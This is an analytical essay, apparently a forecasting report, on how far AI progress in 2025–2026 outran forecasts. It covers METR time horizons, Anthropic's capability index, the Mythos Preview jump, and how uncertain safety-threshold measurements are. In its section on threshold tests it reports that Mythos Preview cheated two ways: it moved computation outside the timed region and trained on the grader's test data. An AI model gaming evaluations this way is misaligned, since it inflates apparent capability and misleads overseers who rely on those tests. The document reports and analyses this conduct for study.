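By November, AI was speeding up AI progress more than *AI 2027* had projected for that date. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, largely because AI was helping with the research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, a level the scenario reached five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%. Their model was therefore too slow on this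 measure, although the scenario they had written earlier was too fast on most measures. Todd notes that the two are different kinds of forecast, since *AI 2027* described the path its writers considered most likely, and they thought a slower course more probable than a faster one.

### Why the errors come together

Many of these misses date from a period when the trend was changing. Epoch AI tested for such a change by simulating forecasts. It fitted eight kinds of curve to results on four measures of capability up to a certain date, then checked how well each curve predicted the results of models from the next six months. It then added one more result and repeated the process. A curve that fits only the past does badly on this test, because it is scored on results that weren't used to fit it.

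The best predictor on three of the four measures was a pair of straight lines, one for models that reason before answering and a lower, flatter one for the rest. Those three were the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of maths benchmarks. A single straight line did best on the fourth, which was based on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks on which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools. This might be because developers hadn't concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks of that kind, but WeirdML also had only about a year of results from before the change. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on the first three measures, so even in hindsight it's unclear from the data how fast progress had become.

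Forecasters at the time had much less to go on. METR's original estimate was that horizons doubled every seven months. It mentioned a possible speedup to every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons* points out that this rested on six data points. Small differences in doubling time matter a great deal over a year:

| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year, starting from 5 hours |
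|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 16 hours |
| 4 months | 8 times | 40 hours |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 50 hours |

Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours covers almost exactly the gap between the first two rows. She was mostly unsure which trend AI progress would follow. Todd says he often put his early forecasts halfway between the slow trend and the fast one. This makes his worst error smaller, but his forecast will be wrong whichever trend continues.

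A jump also looks much like a change of slope at first. Suppose an index has been rising by 6 points a year, then jumps by 3 points and starts to rise by 15 a year. Three months after the jump, it is up nearly 7 points. A forecaster who treats this as a one-off jump and expects the old slope to resume will predict a gain of about 11 points over the whole year, but the actual gain will be 18. More data would reveal the mistake, but only after most of the year had passed.

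Several forecasters expected the fast period to end. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. The doubling time of 3.6 months in November shows no slowdown yet. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a similar expectation, since reversed, that progress in 2026 would be a bit slower than in 2025.

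The shape of benchmark scores added to the error. When a score is far below the middle of its S-curve, a fixed gain in capability multiplies the score instead of adding a fixed number of points. Todd hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% reflects about as large a gain in capability as a rise from 10% to 20%. Anyone who extended the early scores in a straight line would have forecast scores that were too low, even if capability had grown at a constant rate.

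A new training method can raise results on many benchmarks at once, so people who rely on the same old trend will all be wrong in the same direction. Taking the median of hundreds of forecasts removes individual errors but not this shared one. A developer runs the same risk when it changes its training recipe.

### How much of this is aiming error

A forecast of the best benchmark score by a certain date depends on how much developers will spend and how much that spending will raise scores. A developer decides its own spending, so only mistakes about the effect of spending on scores are aiming errors.

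Suppose an outside forecaster believes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 points to an index, and expects compute to grow tenfold in a year. The forecast is then a gain of 8 points. Compute actually grows about thirtyfold, which is one and a half factors of ten, and each factor of ten adds 10 points, so the index gains 15 and the forecast is 7 points too low. A developer that had the same belief about returns but knew its own compute budget would have predicted a gain of 12 and missed by 3, so 4 of the forecaster's 7 points of error came from not knowing the budget.

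The two mistakes can also partly cancel out. In an earlier tournament on the forecasting website Metaculus, forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in compute, according to an analysis published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. If they had known how little compute would grow, they would presumably have forecast even lower scores and missed by more. In that case, the error in their score forecasts understates how badly they misjudged the improvement that a given amount of compute would produce.

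Separating the two is difficult even with unusual access. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the findings. METR's central estimate was that progress on well-defined tasks had doubled in speed, but its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks. The central estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from other companies. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

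Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, replied that another kind of spending matters: the compute researchers use for experiments. He used a simple model of software progress:

rate of progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI doubles the effective amount of labour, progress becomes 2^0.55 ≈ 1.46 times as fast with research compute unchanged, and twice as fast if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand labour and compute together, and that allowing for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. Compute growth also makes progress in single models hard to interpret. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggests that an apparent acceleration in early 2026 might come from one unusually large increase in training compute.

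Outside forecasters also lack results that developers already have. While the 2025 survey was still open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast before the announcement was around 30% below the eventual result, and the median afterwards was around 10% above it. OpenAI had that score before the public did, and a developer usually has many others from small training runs and unreleased models.

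Forecasters with better information can still be biased. Todd finds that the leaders of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. These leaders have commercial reasons to promise rapid progress, so their public statements may differ from the predictions their engineers use.

A public forecast can also prove accurate when one company misses its capability target, if a rival reaches the forecast level. Detecting the miss would require the company's private prediction, and companies guard such material closely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even Anthropic's own researchers were significantly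 uncertain about what it showed overall.

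## New models compared with their developers' expectations

The most direct evidence of aiming error would be a comparison of a developer's written forecast from before training with the finished model. Very few such comparisons are public. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's loss and programming score are the best-known case from a leading company, and Marin's registered forecast for its Delphi models is the most open. Most others remain private. For example, the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment included details of forecasts, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

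For most models, outsiders can only compare the result with the trend of earlier models, which can differ from the developer's forecast. Suppose the trend points to an index score of 156 for the next model, but the developer has tripled its training budget and expects 162. If the model scores 160, it is 4 points above the trend but 2 points below the developer's forecast.

### Models that fell short of hopes

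GPT-4.5, which OpenAI called Orion internally, comes closest to a case with a stated target. In November 2024, about three months before its release, Bloomberg reported that the model had not reached the performance OpenAI wanted and had done badly on coding questions outside its training. Members of the GPT-4.5 team gave a more favourable account in a conversation that OpenAI published in April 2025. They recalled setting out to build a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, and felt they had reached that target in terms of effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms.

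Both accounts can be true, because effective compute is closer to an input than to a capability, while the hopes Bloomberg described were about what the model could do. OpenAI may have hit its target for effective compute, which it knew how to forecast, but fallen short on the capabilities its users cared about.

Meta had similar trouble with Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest of a family of models it announced in April 2025. While Behemoth was still training, Meta published scores that put it ahead of GPT-4.5 on several maths and science benchmarks. In May, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had delayed the release because its engineers were struggling to improve the model enough. Some staff doubted that it improved on earlier versions enough to justify a launch. Neither newspaper gave a numerical target, so outsiders can't calculate how far either model fell short.

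Some outside researchers had also thought 2025 might bring faster progress. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalled finding fairly good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, a little under two doublings short. Horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, so the gap equaled roughly eight months of progress. Greenblatt noted that developers had by then completed several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's and had greatly expanded reinforcement learning, without any very large jump in capability. A developer who had relied on extra compute to bring a model within a target capability range could easily have undershot.

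### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case of a model exceeding its developer's expectations. When Anthropic released the model in April 2026, it introduced a test for acceleration based on the AECI, its internal capabilities index. The test includes only models that scored higher than every earlier Anthropic model. It fits one straight line to the scores before a chosen break and another to the scores after it, then compares their slopes. Anthropic placed the break at three different models, and the later slope was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier one.

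The choice of break matters so much because there are few models. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the index rose by 15.5 points per year before it and 28.8 after it. With the break at the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 15.7 and 67.4. The 67.4 rate covers only the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, so the higher ratio mostly reflects a single jump. When Anthropic varied the benchmarks and the method, the upward bend remained, but its size changed a lot. Mythos Preview's score also had wide error bars because few benchmarks were hard enough for it.

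Mythos's departure from the trend looks smaller on the public index than on Anthropic's. *How good is Mythos?* (2026) used the published benchmark scores and Epoch AI's code to estimate an ECI of about 160.4, one month ahead of the trend, with a range from one month behind to 3.7 months ahead. Replacing a flawed coding benchmark with a better one and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, or two months ahead. The same analysis put the model five to seven months ahead on Anthropic's index.

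Anthropic's chart compares Mythos Preview only with Anthropic's own earlier models, so a company that catches up with its rivals appears to accelerate. That is still the better comparison for estimating aiming error, because a developer extrapolates from its own earlier models. The figures for both trends may be somewhat too high, because the analysis dated other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, when only selected partners could use it.

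Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It interviewed the people involved, who confirmed that the AI models available at the time had given them no significant help, but it withheld the details because the research was commercially sensitive. It added that the slope could only reflect help from earlier models, since Mythos Preview had not yet contributed to a successor. Anthropic also investigated early reports that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries by itself, and found some of the discoveries less significant than they first seemed. In some of those cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach specified by a person.

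If a discovery makes an old scaling curve obsolete, aiming a model at a target capability level is no easier when humans made the discovery than when an AI did. Anthropic may still have expected much of the gain, since a company normally tries an advance on small models before using it in a large one.

Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced nine days later, showed no such jump. Anthropic fitted a line through eight of its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was about 1.0 point above that line, within the usual error, while Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* takes this as a sign that Mythos Preview was ahead because it was larger. It adds that Anthropic probably evaluated the model after a longer delay than usual, which would also make it look further ahead.

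Anthropic produced two models within two weeks that differed by almost 5 points relative to the same trend line. If size explains the difference, there was no single trend value for "Anthropic's next model" in April 2026. A forecast has to specify which model in the family it is for.

### A larger lead in building exploits

Mythos Preview may have been further ahead of public trends in hacking than in general capability, where it was one or two months ahead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index. Most of them test exploit development, or turning a known software flaw into a working attack. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from about the same time, was about three months ahead, with an interval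 of 1 to 5 months.

*How good is Mythos?* had reached a different answer a few weeks earlier, with a pooled estimate across security tests that put Mythos Preview only 0.75 months ahead of trend. On CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, almost exactly what the trend predicted. Its score on a Microsoft test of writing rules to detect attacks was also on trend.

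Epoch AI found two reasons for the disagreement. Some testers had used an early checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, while the version that partners received in April was much stronger. Several of the tests were also too easy to separate the two models, and harder ones came out later. The UK's AI Security Institute had also tested models on two simulated network attacks. No model had completed the harder one when *How good is Mythos?* appeared, but the April version later did so in three of ten attempts.

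This makes Epoch AI's figure the better guide to exploit development, though an interval of 3 to 13 months is too wide for a precise estimate. The difference between the checkpoint and the April version also matters for aiming. A developer that measured hacking skill at the checkpoint and assumed the rest of training would add little would have underestimated the released model's skill by months of progress.

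Progress at finding flaws is harder to judge than progress at exploiting them. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, and earlier models might have found many of the same ones with that much spending. In curl, heavily checked networking software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer of curl saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had.

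### One step against a narrow window

One outside analyst read the scores off Anthropic's chart as about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, a gain of 8 points in two months. At the earlier rate of 15.7 points a year, two months would have brought 2.6 points:

15.7 × 2/12 ≈ 2.6

8 / 15.7 ≈ 0.51 years, or about six months

The excess is 8 − 2.6 = 5.4 points, close to the 5.8 that Anthropic calculated from its own line.

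Suppose a safety plan needed a model between 155 and 159 on this index. Opus 4.6 would be too weak and Mythos Preview too capable, with the whole window between them. More generally, if models improve in equal steps of s points and nobody aims them, the chance that one lands inside a window of width w is w/s, up to a maximum of 100%:

| Width of window | Steps of 2.6 points | Steps of 8 points |
|---|---|---|
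| 2 points | 77% | 25% |
| 4 points | 100% | 50% |
| 6 points | 100% | 75% |
| 8 points | 100% | 100% |

If a developer had relied on the old rate and aimed for the middle of the target window, an excess of 5.4 points would have put the model above it unless the window was at least 11 points wide.

Training models of several sizes partly solves this problem, because it gives a developer several chances to land in the target window. On the same reading of the chart, Opus 4.7 would have scored between 156 and 157, inside the hypothetical window that Mythos Preview overshot. But the developer would already have built Mythos Preview.

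A large step also makes it harder for each generation to help align the next. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 5 corrected a model 2 points above it on the public ECI. The estimates in *How good is Mythos?* put the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at 5 to 6 points on that index, which is 2.5 to 3 times the gap in the experiment.

### A lasting change of pace

In April 2026, Mythos Preview could have been an outlier. By November, METR had much more data because Anthropic had given it benchmark scores for unreleased models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated models by when most Anthropic employees could use them. This put released and unreleased models on the same timeline and avoided distortion from launch timing.

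In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and then. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing an assumption about how the difficulty of test tasks is distributed gave a wider range of 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well. The index alone is therefore not enough to rule out that the pace had barely changed.

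METR's overall estimate of a doubling was also based on other evidence, and not everyone on the team agreed with it. The newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump. But Anthropic had a fairly slow stretch before late 2025, which could make the later rise look steeper than it was.

Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons why METR's estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' capabilities, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or near 3.

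The assessment also shows how hard it is for a company to tell whether it has crossed a threshold it set for itself. Anthropic's safety policy treats it as an early warning if AI doubles the pace of progress. In August 2026, the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, the private version of the report had a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report.

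The figures 1.97 and 2 differ by 1.5%, far less than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had crossed it. She took no part in her colleagues' assessment and saw none of the redacted evidence. Anthropic had stated that week, in its share-offering filing, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

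### What a changing rate does to a forecast

Suppose that a developer's index used to rise by 15 points a year, and that it wants to know how capable its best model will be in six months. The answer depends on how much faster progress has become:

| Pace compared with the old rate | Gain in six months | Error of a forecast at the old rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.5 points | 0 |
| 1.1 | 8.3 points | 0.8 points |
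| 1.5 | 11.3 points | 3.8 points |
| 1.9 | 14.3 points | 6.8 points |
| 2.8 | 21.0 points | 13.5 points |

Updating the forecast helps only partly. A developer that adopted METR's central estimate of 1.9 would expect a gain of 14.3 points. If the true ratio were anywhere between 1.5 and 2.8, the model could land from 3 points below that forecast to almost 7 above it. The larger possible error is an overshoot, which is also the more dangerous kind.

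A forecast is worse still if the pace keeps rising. Suppose it starts at 15 points a year and doubles every year. The gain after t years is then

gain = 15 × (2^t − 1) / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.69. After six months the gain is 9.0 points, only 1.5 more than a straight line would give. After one year it is 21.6 points instead of 15, and after two years it is 65 instead of 30. A straight line can therefore serve for the next model and fail badly for the one after it.

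Whether the pace will keep rising depends on how much AI labour adds to research output. Cotra starts from a doubling in the pace of overall progress. Training compute was not growing any faster, so algorithmic progress had to more than double its pace, perhaps to two or three times the old rate. Like Tadepalli, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Algorithmic progress then grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement over time. She guesses that labour must now be around ten times as productive.

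Anthropic had made a similar calculation in April and found a much higher requirement. Its technical staff estimated at the time that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the speed of overall progress, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times larger, or about forty-fold. In October, employees estimated their gain at about twelve-fold in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

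A twelve-fold uplift in labour is enough to double the rate of progress on Cotra's estimate, but far less than a doubling would require on Anthropic's. If progress rises as a fixed power of labour, Anthropic's figures imply that a twelve-fold uplift makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast. At an old rate of 15 points a year, the difference between 1.6 and 2 times is 3 points in six months. A developer that knew its own staff, budget and computing plans exactly could still miss by that much if it used the wrong exponent for labour.

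The acceleration might also fade. Cotra notes that the uplift from AI has to keep growing just to hold progress at the faster pace, because hiring more people can't make up for ideas becoming harder to find. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR has so far found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Lifland and colleagues responded to METR's estimate by moving their forecasts for fully automated AI research into 2027. Even the most bullish of them had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

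### Which models get studied

Surprising models attract the most analysis, so the available analyses give a poor picture of the typical aiming error. Mythos Preview, for example, prompted detailed studies of how far ahead of trend it was. Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Anthropic also found that Claude Mythos 5, its most capable model when it launched in June, was on the expected trendline for AI research skills. Outsiders have much less reason to write about results like these, although they are just as informative about aiming error.

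Picking out the most surprising model inflates the apparent error, even when models differ from the trend only by chance. If ten models scatter around a trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest will be about 3.1 points above it on average. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above, which selection alone would not explain. If the standard deviation were 4 points, however, the highest of ten would average 6.2 points above the trend, and Mythos Preview would look ordinary. Anthropic's line has only eight earlier models, so it is hard to be sure how large the scatter is.

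The choice of models can also change the measured rate. Anthropic's test leaves out any model that didn't set a record, so Opus 4.7 had no effect on the slope even though it fell almost on the old trend line. Epoch AI checked its findings on acceleration with four versions of the data. One included all the main numbered releases from three leading companies, whether or not they set records. Another filled in the days between records, because frequent releases can otherwise look like faster progress. The main conclusions held in all four, so the acceleration across the industry doesn't come merely from counting record-setters.

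Undershoots are harder to count than overshoots. A company can delay a disappointing model, give it a more modest name or never release it, leaving outsiders with no score to compare with the trend. The public record therefore probably makes developers look more prone to overshoot than they are. An unbiased estimate would need the scores of every model a company trained, including unreleased models, and the forecasts its staff made beforehand.

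## How finely a finished model's level can be measured

A developer can confirm that a finished model is inside its capability window only if the uncertainty in its measurements is narrower than the window. In March 2026, after correcting a modelling mistake, METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If a safety plan had called for a horizon between 8 and 16 hours, the estimate would have been in the middle of the window, but the interval would have extended past both ends.

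That interval spans 3.6 doublings. At the Epoch Capabilities Index's original rate of about 5 points per doubling, this is about 18 points, or at least three times the estimated gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The interval also overlaps heavily with the one for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5. METR had estimated that model's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) tells readers to take such ranges literally. The note's author, who helped develop the time horizon, had no idea whether Opus 4.5's true figure was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

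### Why the interval is so wide

METR calculates the interval by drawing a random selection of task families from its test, then of tasks and attempts within them, fitting the curve again, and repeating this many times. The interval shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks were in the test.

The roughly 230 tasks have to cover everything from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes over 30 hours (METR, 2026). Only 19 of the software tasks take people more than eight hours. For a weaker model, many tasks are shorter and many are longer than the length at which the fitted curve falls to 50%, and these tasks constrain the curve. For a model like Opus 4.6, very few tasks are longer, so the estimate depends on how steeply the curve was already falling.

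The time-horizon formula shows how sensitive this makes the result. If a model succeeds at a fraction p of tasks of length t, its horizon is

h = t × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With β = 0.6, close to the fitted value for Opus 4.6, success on eight-hour tasks translates into these horizons:

| Success rate on 8-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 40% | 4 hours |
| 50% | 8 hours |
| 60% | 16 hours |
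| 70% | 33 hours |
| 80% | 81 hours |

If a model either passes or fails each of 19 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 19), or about 11 percentage points. Luck in the choice of tasks can therefore easily halve or double the measured horizon.

Failures on very short tasks can also raise the estimate. The curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few careless failures make its slope shallower and move the 50% point toward longer tasks. When METR changed every Opus 4.6 result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the new results were strictly better.

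Other defensible choices moved the estimate further:

| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 12 hours |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Correcting for noise in the human times | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| Both changes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

The drop on private tasks came almost entirely from a handful of public machine-learning tasks that Opus 4.6 did very well on. Anthropic told METR it had not trained on those tasks, and METR suspects the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result. The correction for noise is needed because people differ so much in how long they take. About 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. In data this noisy, the longest ratings tend to be too long, which inflates the horizons of the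 strongest models. METR is very unsure how large the correction should be.

Other corrections go the opposite way. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) found that accounting for people's failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that affects all models alike barely changes the trend. A developer can therefore know quite well how fast its models are improving without knowing whether the latest one has a time horizon of 5 hours or 12 hours.

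Comparing two models on the same tasks also removes some of the error. Even then, METR thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

### Adding longer tasks

When METR (2026) enlarged its test in January, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models. In May it added a result for an early version of Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. METR listed Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the recent models for which it had not published a time horizon.

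The November update added much longer tasks and found horizons of about a working week, but Kinniment and colleagues say in their title that the capabilities they track "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, the lengths of the added tasks are estimates. If they are as noisy as METR's earlier estimates, a task rated at 40 hours has a one-in-five chance of actually taking less than 10 hours or more than 160.

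Random error from the choice of tasks shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. To cut Opus 4.6's interval from 3.6 doublings to one, METR would need roughly 13 times as many tasks that take more than eight hours, or about 250 in total. Timing one person on each would take at least 2,000 hours, compared with 2,529 hours for all the human attempts in the original study.

A plan that needs high reliability is even harder to check. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% were faulty, every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

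### Error bars on the index

Anthropic calculated the error bars on its internal index, the AECI, by fitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of its benchmarks. The bars show the range that contains 95% of the resulting scores. The bars for Mythos Preview were large because most of the benchmarks were too easy for it.

An easy benchmark contributes little because a wide range of capability levels produces nearly the same score. In the index formula, an error in a benchmark score turns into an error in capability C of

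error in C = error in score / (α × p × (1 − p))

where p is the expected score and α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 2, an error of one percentage point has these effects:

| Expected score | Error in C |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 90% | 0.06 |
| 99% | 0.51 |

The same small error in a benchmark score affects the estimate of a model's level 25 times as much at 99% as at 50%. Once a model scores near the top of most benchmarks, its index score depends on the few hard ones that remain, and it shifts noticeably whenever the index is refitted without one of them.

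Anthropic's bars are probably too narrow as well, because any two random selections of 80% share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average of independent benchmarks, the refits would vary only √(0.2/0.8), or half, as much as scores from fresh sets as large as the full one. The AECI isn't a plain average, so the factor may differ. The refits also don't cover benchmarks that Anthropic doesn't run. Anthropic names the selection of benchmarks as its greatest uncertainty, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

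### When a model passes the tests

To apply a safety threshold, a developer only needs to know whether a model is above or below it. In April 2026, Anthropic's policy set such a threshold for automated research. A model would cross it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it dramatically sped up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

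Anthropic had used a set of research tasks to rule this out. A model that failed them lacked skills it would need to cross the threshold, though passing them didn't prove that a model had crossed it. Three of the tasks had a mark that Anthropic equated with 40 hours of skilled human work:

| Task | 40-hour mark | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level chip code | 300 times | 252 times | 190 times | 399 times |
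| Forecasting time series (error, lower is better) | Below 5.3 | 5.71 | 5.8 | 4.55 |
| Writing a compiler (complex tests passed) | 90% | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Mythos Preview passed two of the three 40-hour marks and every shorter one. Anthropic concluded that the tasks no longer gave evidence that a model was below the threshold and left them out of the decision.

The scores are also too noisy to rank similar models. Opus 4.5 beat its successor, Opus 4.6, on all three tasks but scored lower on the overall index. With an experimental scaffold, Opus 4.6 sped up the chip code by a factor of 427 and would have passed that mark, so its result depended partly on elicitation. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways that Anthropic had not seen before on these tests. It moved computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, and it trained a forecasting model on the grader's own test data.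 Anthropic threw out the attempts it flagged and had people check the top scores. Any cheating it missed would have made the model look more capable than it was.

Some threshold tests could still measure improvement. In a trial, biologists who used Mythos Preview to write a difficult virology protocol averaged 4.3 critical failures out of a possible 18, and Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. But on an automated virology test with a threshold of 0.80, Opus 4.6 scored 0.79 and Mythos Preview scored 0.81, so the two models got different verdicts for almost the same performance.

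### Asking the people who use the model

Without the research tasks, Anthropic relied mainly on its own experience with the model. Its staff had used Mythos Preview extensively, and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer made this judgment after talking with employees and observing their work. Anthropic acknowledged that it was hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgment, because the model did so well on any task clear enough to serve as a formal test.

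A model might also double the pace of progress through a narrow skill, without being able to replace most researchers. Anthropic thought this unlikely because so much talent and computing power already goes into improving models that a doubling would take either very broad ability or an extreme specialised skill. It expected that staff would easily notice such a skill. Anthropic also had evidence that people, not AI, had produced the gains behind Mythos Preview. It concluded that the model was below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

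Part of the evidence was a survey of 18 people. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of being able to after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for the previous model, but it didn't this time. Even if the 18 had been a random sample of staff, one positive answer would be compatible with anything from under 1% to 27% of all staff holding that view. A larger survey would narrow this range, but it wouldn't show whether the staff who held that view were right about the model.

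METR criticized a similar survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on Opus 4.6. METR said the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor, and that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR added that the report's argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

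METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a whole field. METR's updated *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

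An experiment can replace some of this guesswork. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 matched the other group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot measured people's actual results rather than their beliefs, but only on one task, which had a clear numerical score. It also compared only the two models, so it doesn't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

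Outside evaluators can't always run enough tests of their own. When METR (2026) assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on scores from 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, all supplied by Anthropic. METR had ten business days of access and ran a few additional tests. An assessment based largely on the developer's measurements will share many of their errors.

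### What more tasks cannot settle

In August, Anthropic again rated the risk from automated research as low. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's document, found that Anthropic was noticeably less confident in the rating now that models had become too capable for the best task-based tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products. Anthropic nevertheless judged that AI was not yet doubling the speed of its research, with a central estimate just below a twofold speedup. METR reviewed the public report's section on automated research and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that the company's models as of July 15 had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

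Better scores would settle only part of this disagreement. In Cotra's summary of the policy that took effect in July, the threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automation is a plausible cause. The wording doesn't specify how long a rate must last to count as sustained, or how strong the evidence about the cause must be.

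The choice of baseline alone can decide whether a pace of improvement exceeds the threshold. In April, Anthropic published two slopes for its models up to Opus 4.6, one of 13.6 index points a year and one of 15.7. Doubling them gives thresholds of 27.2 and 31.4. A pace of 29 points a year would exceed the first threshold but not the second, even if Anthropic knew every model's score exactly.

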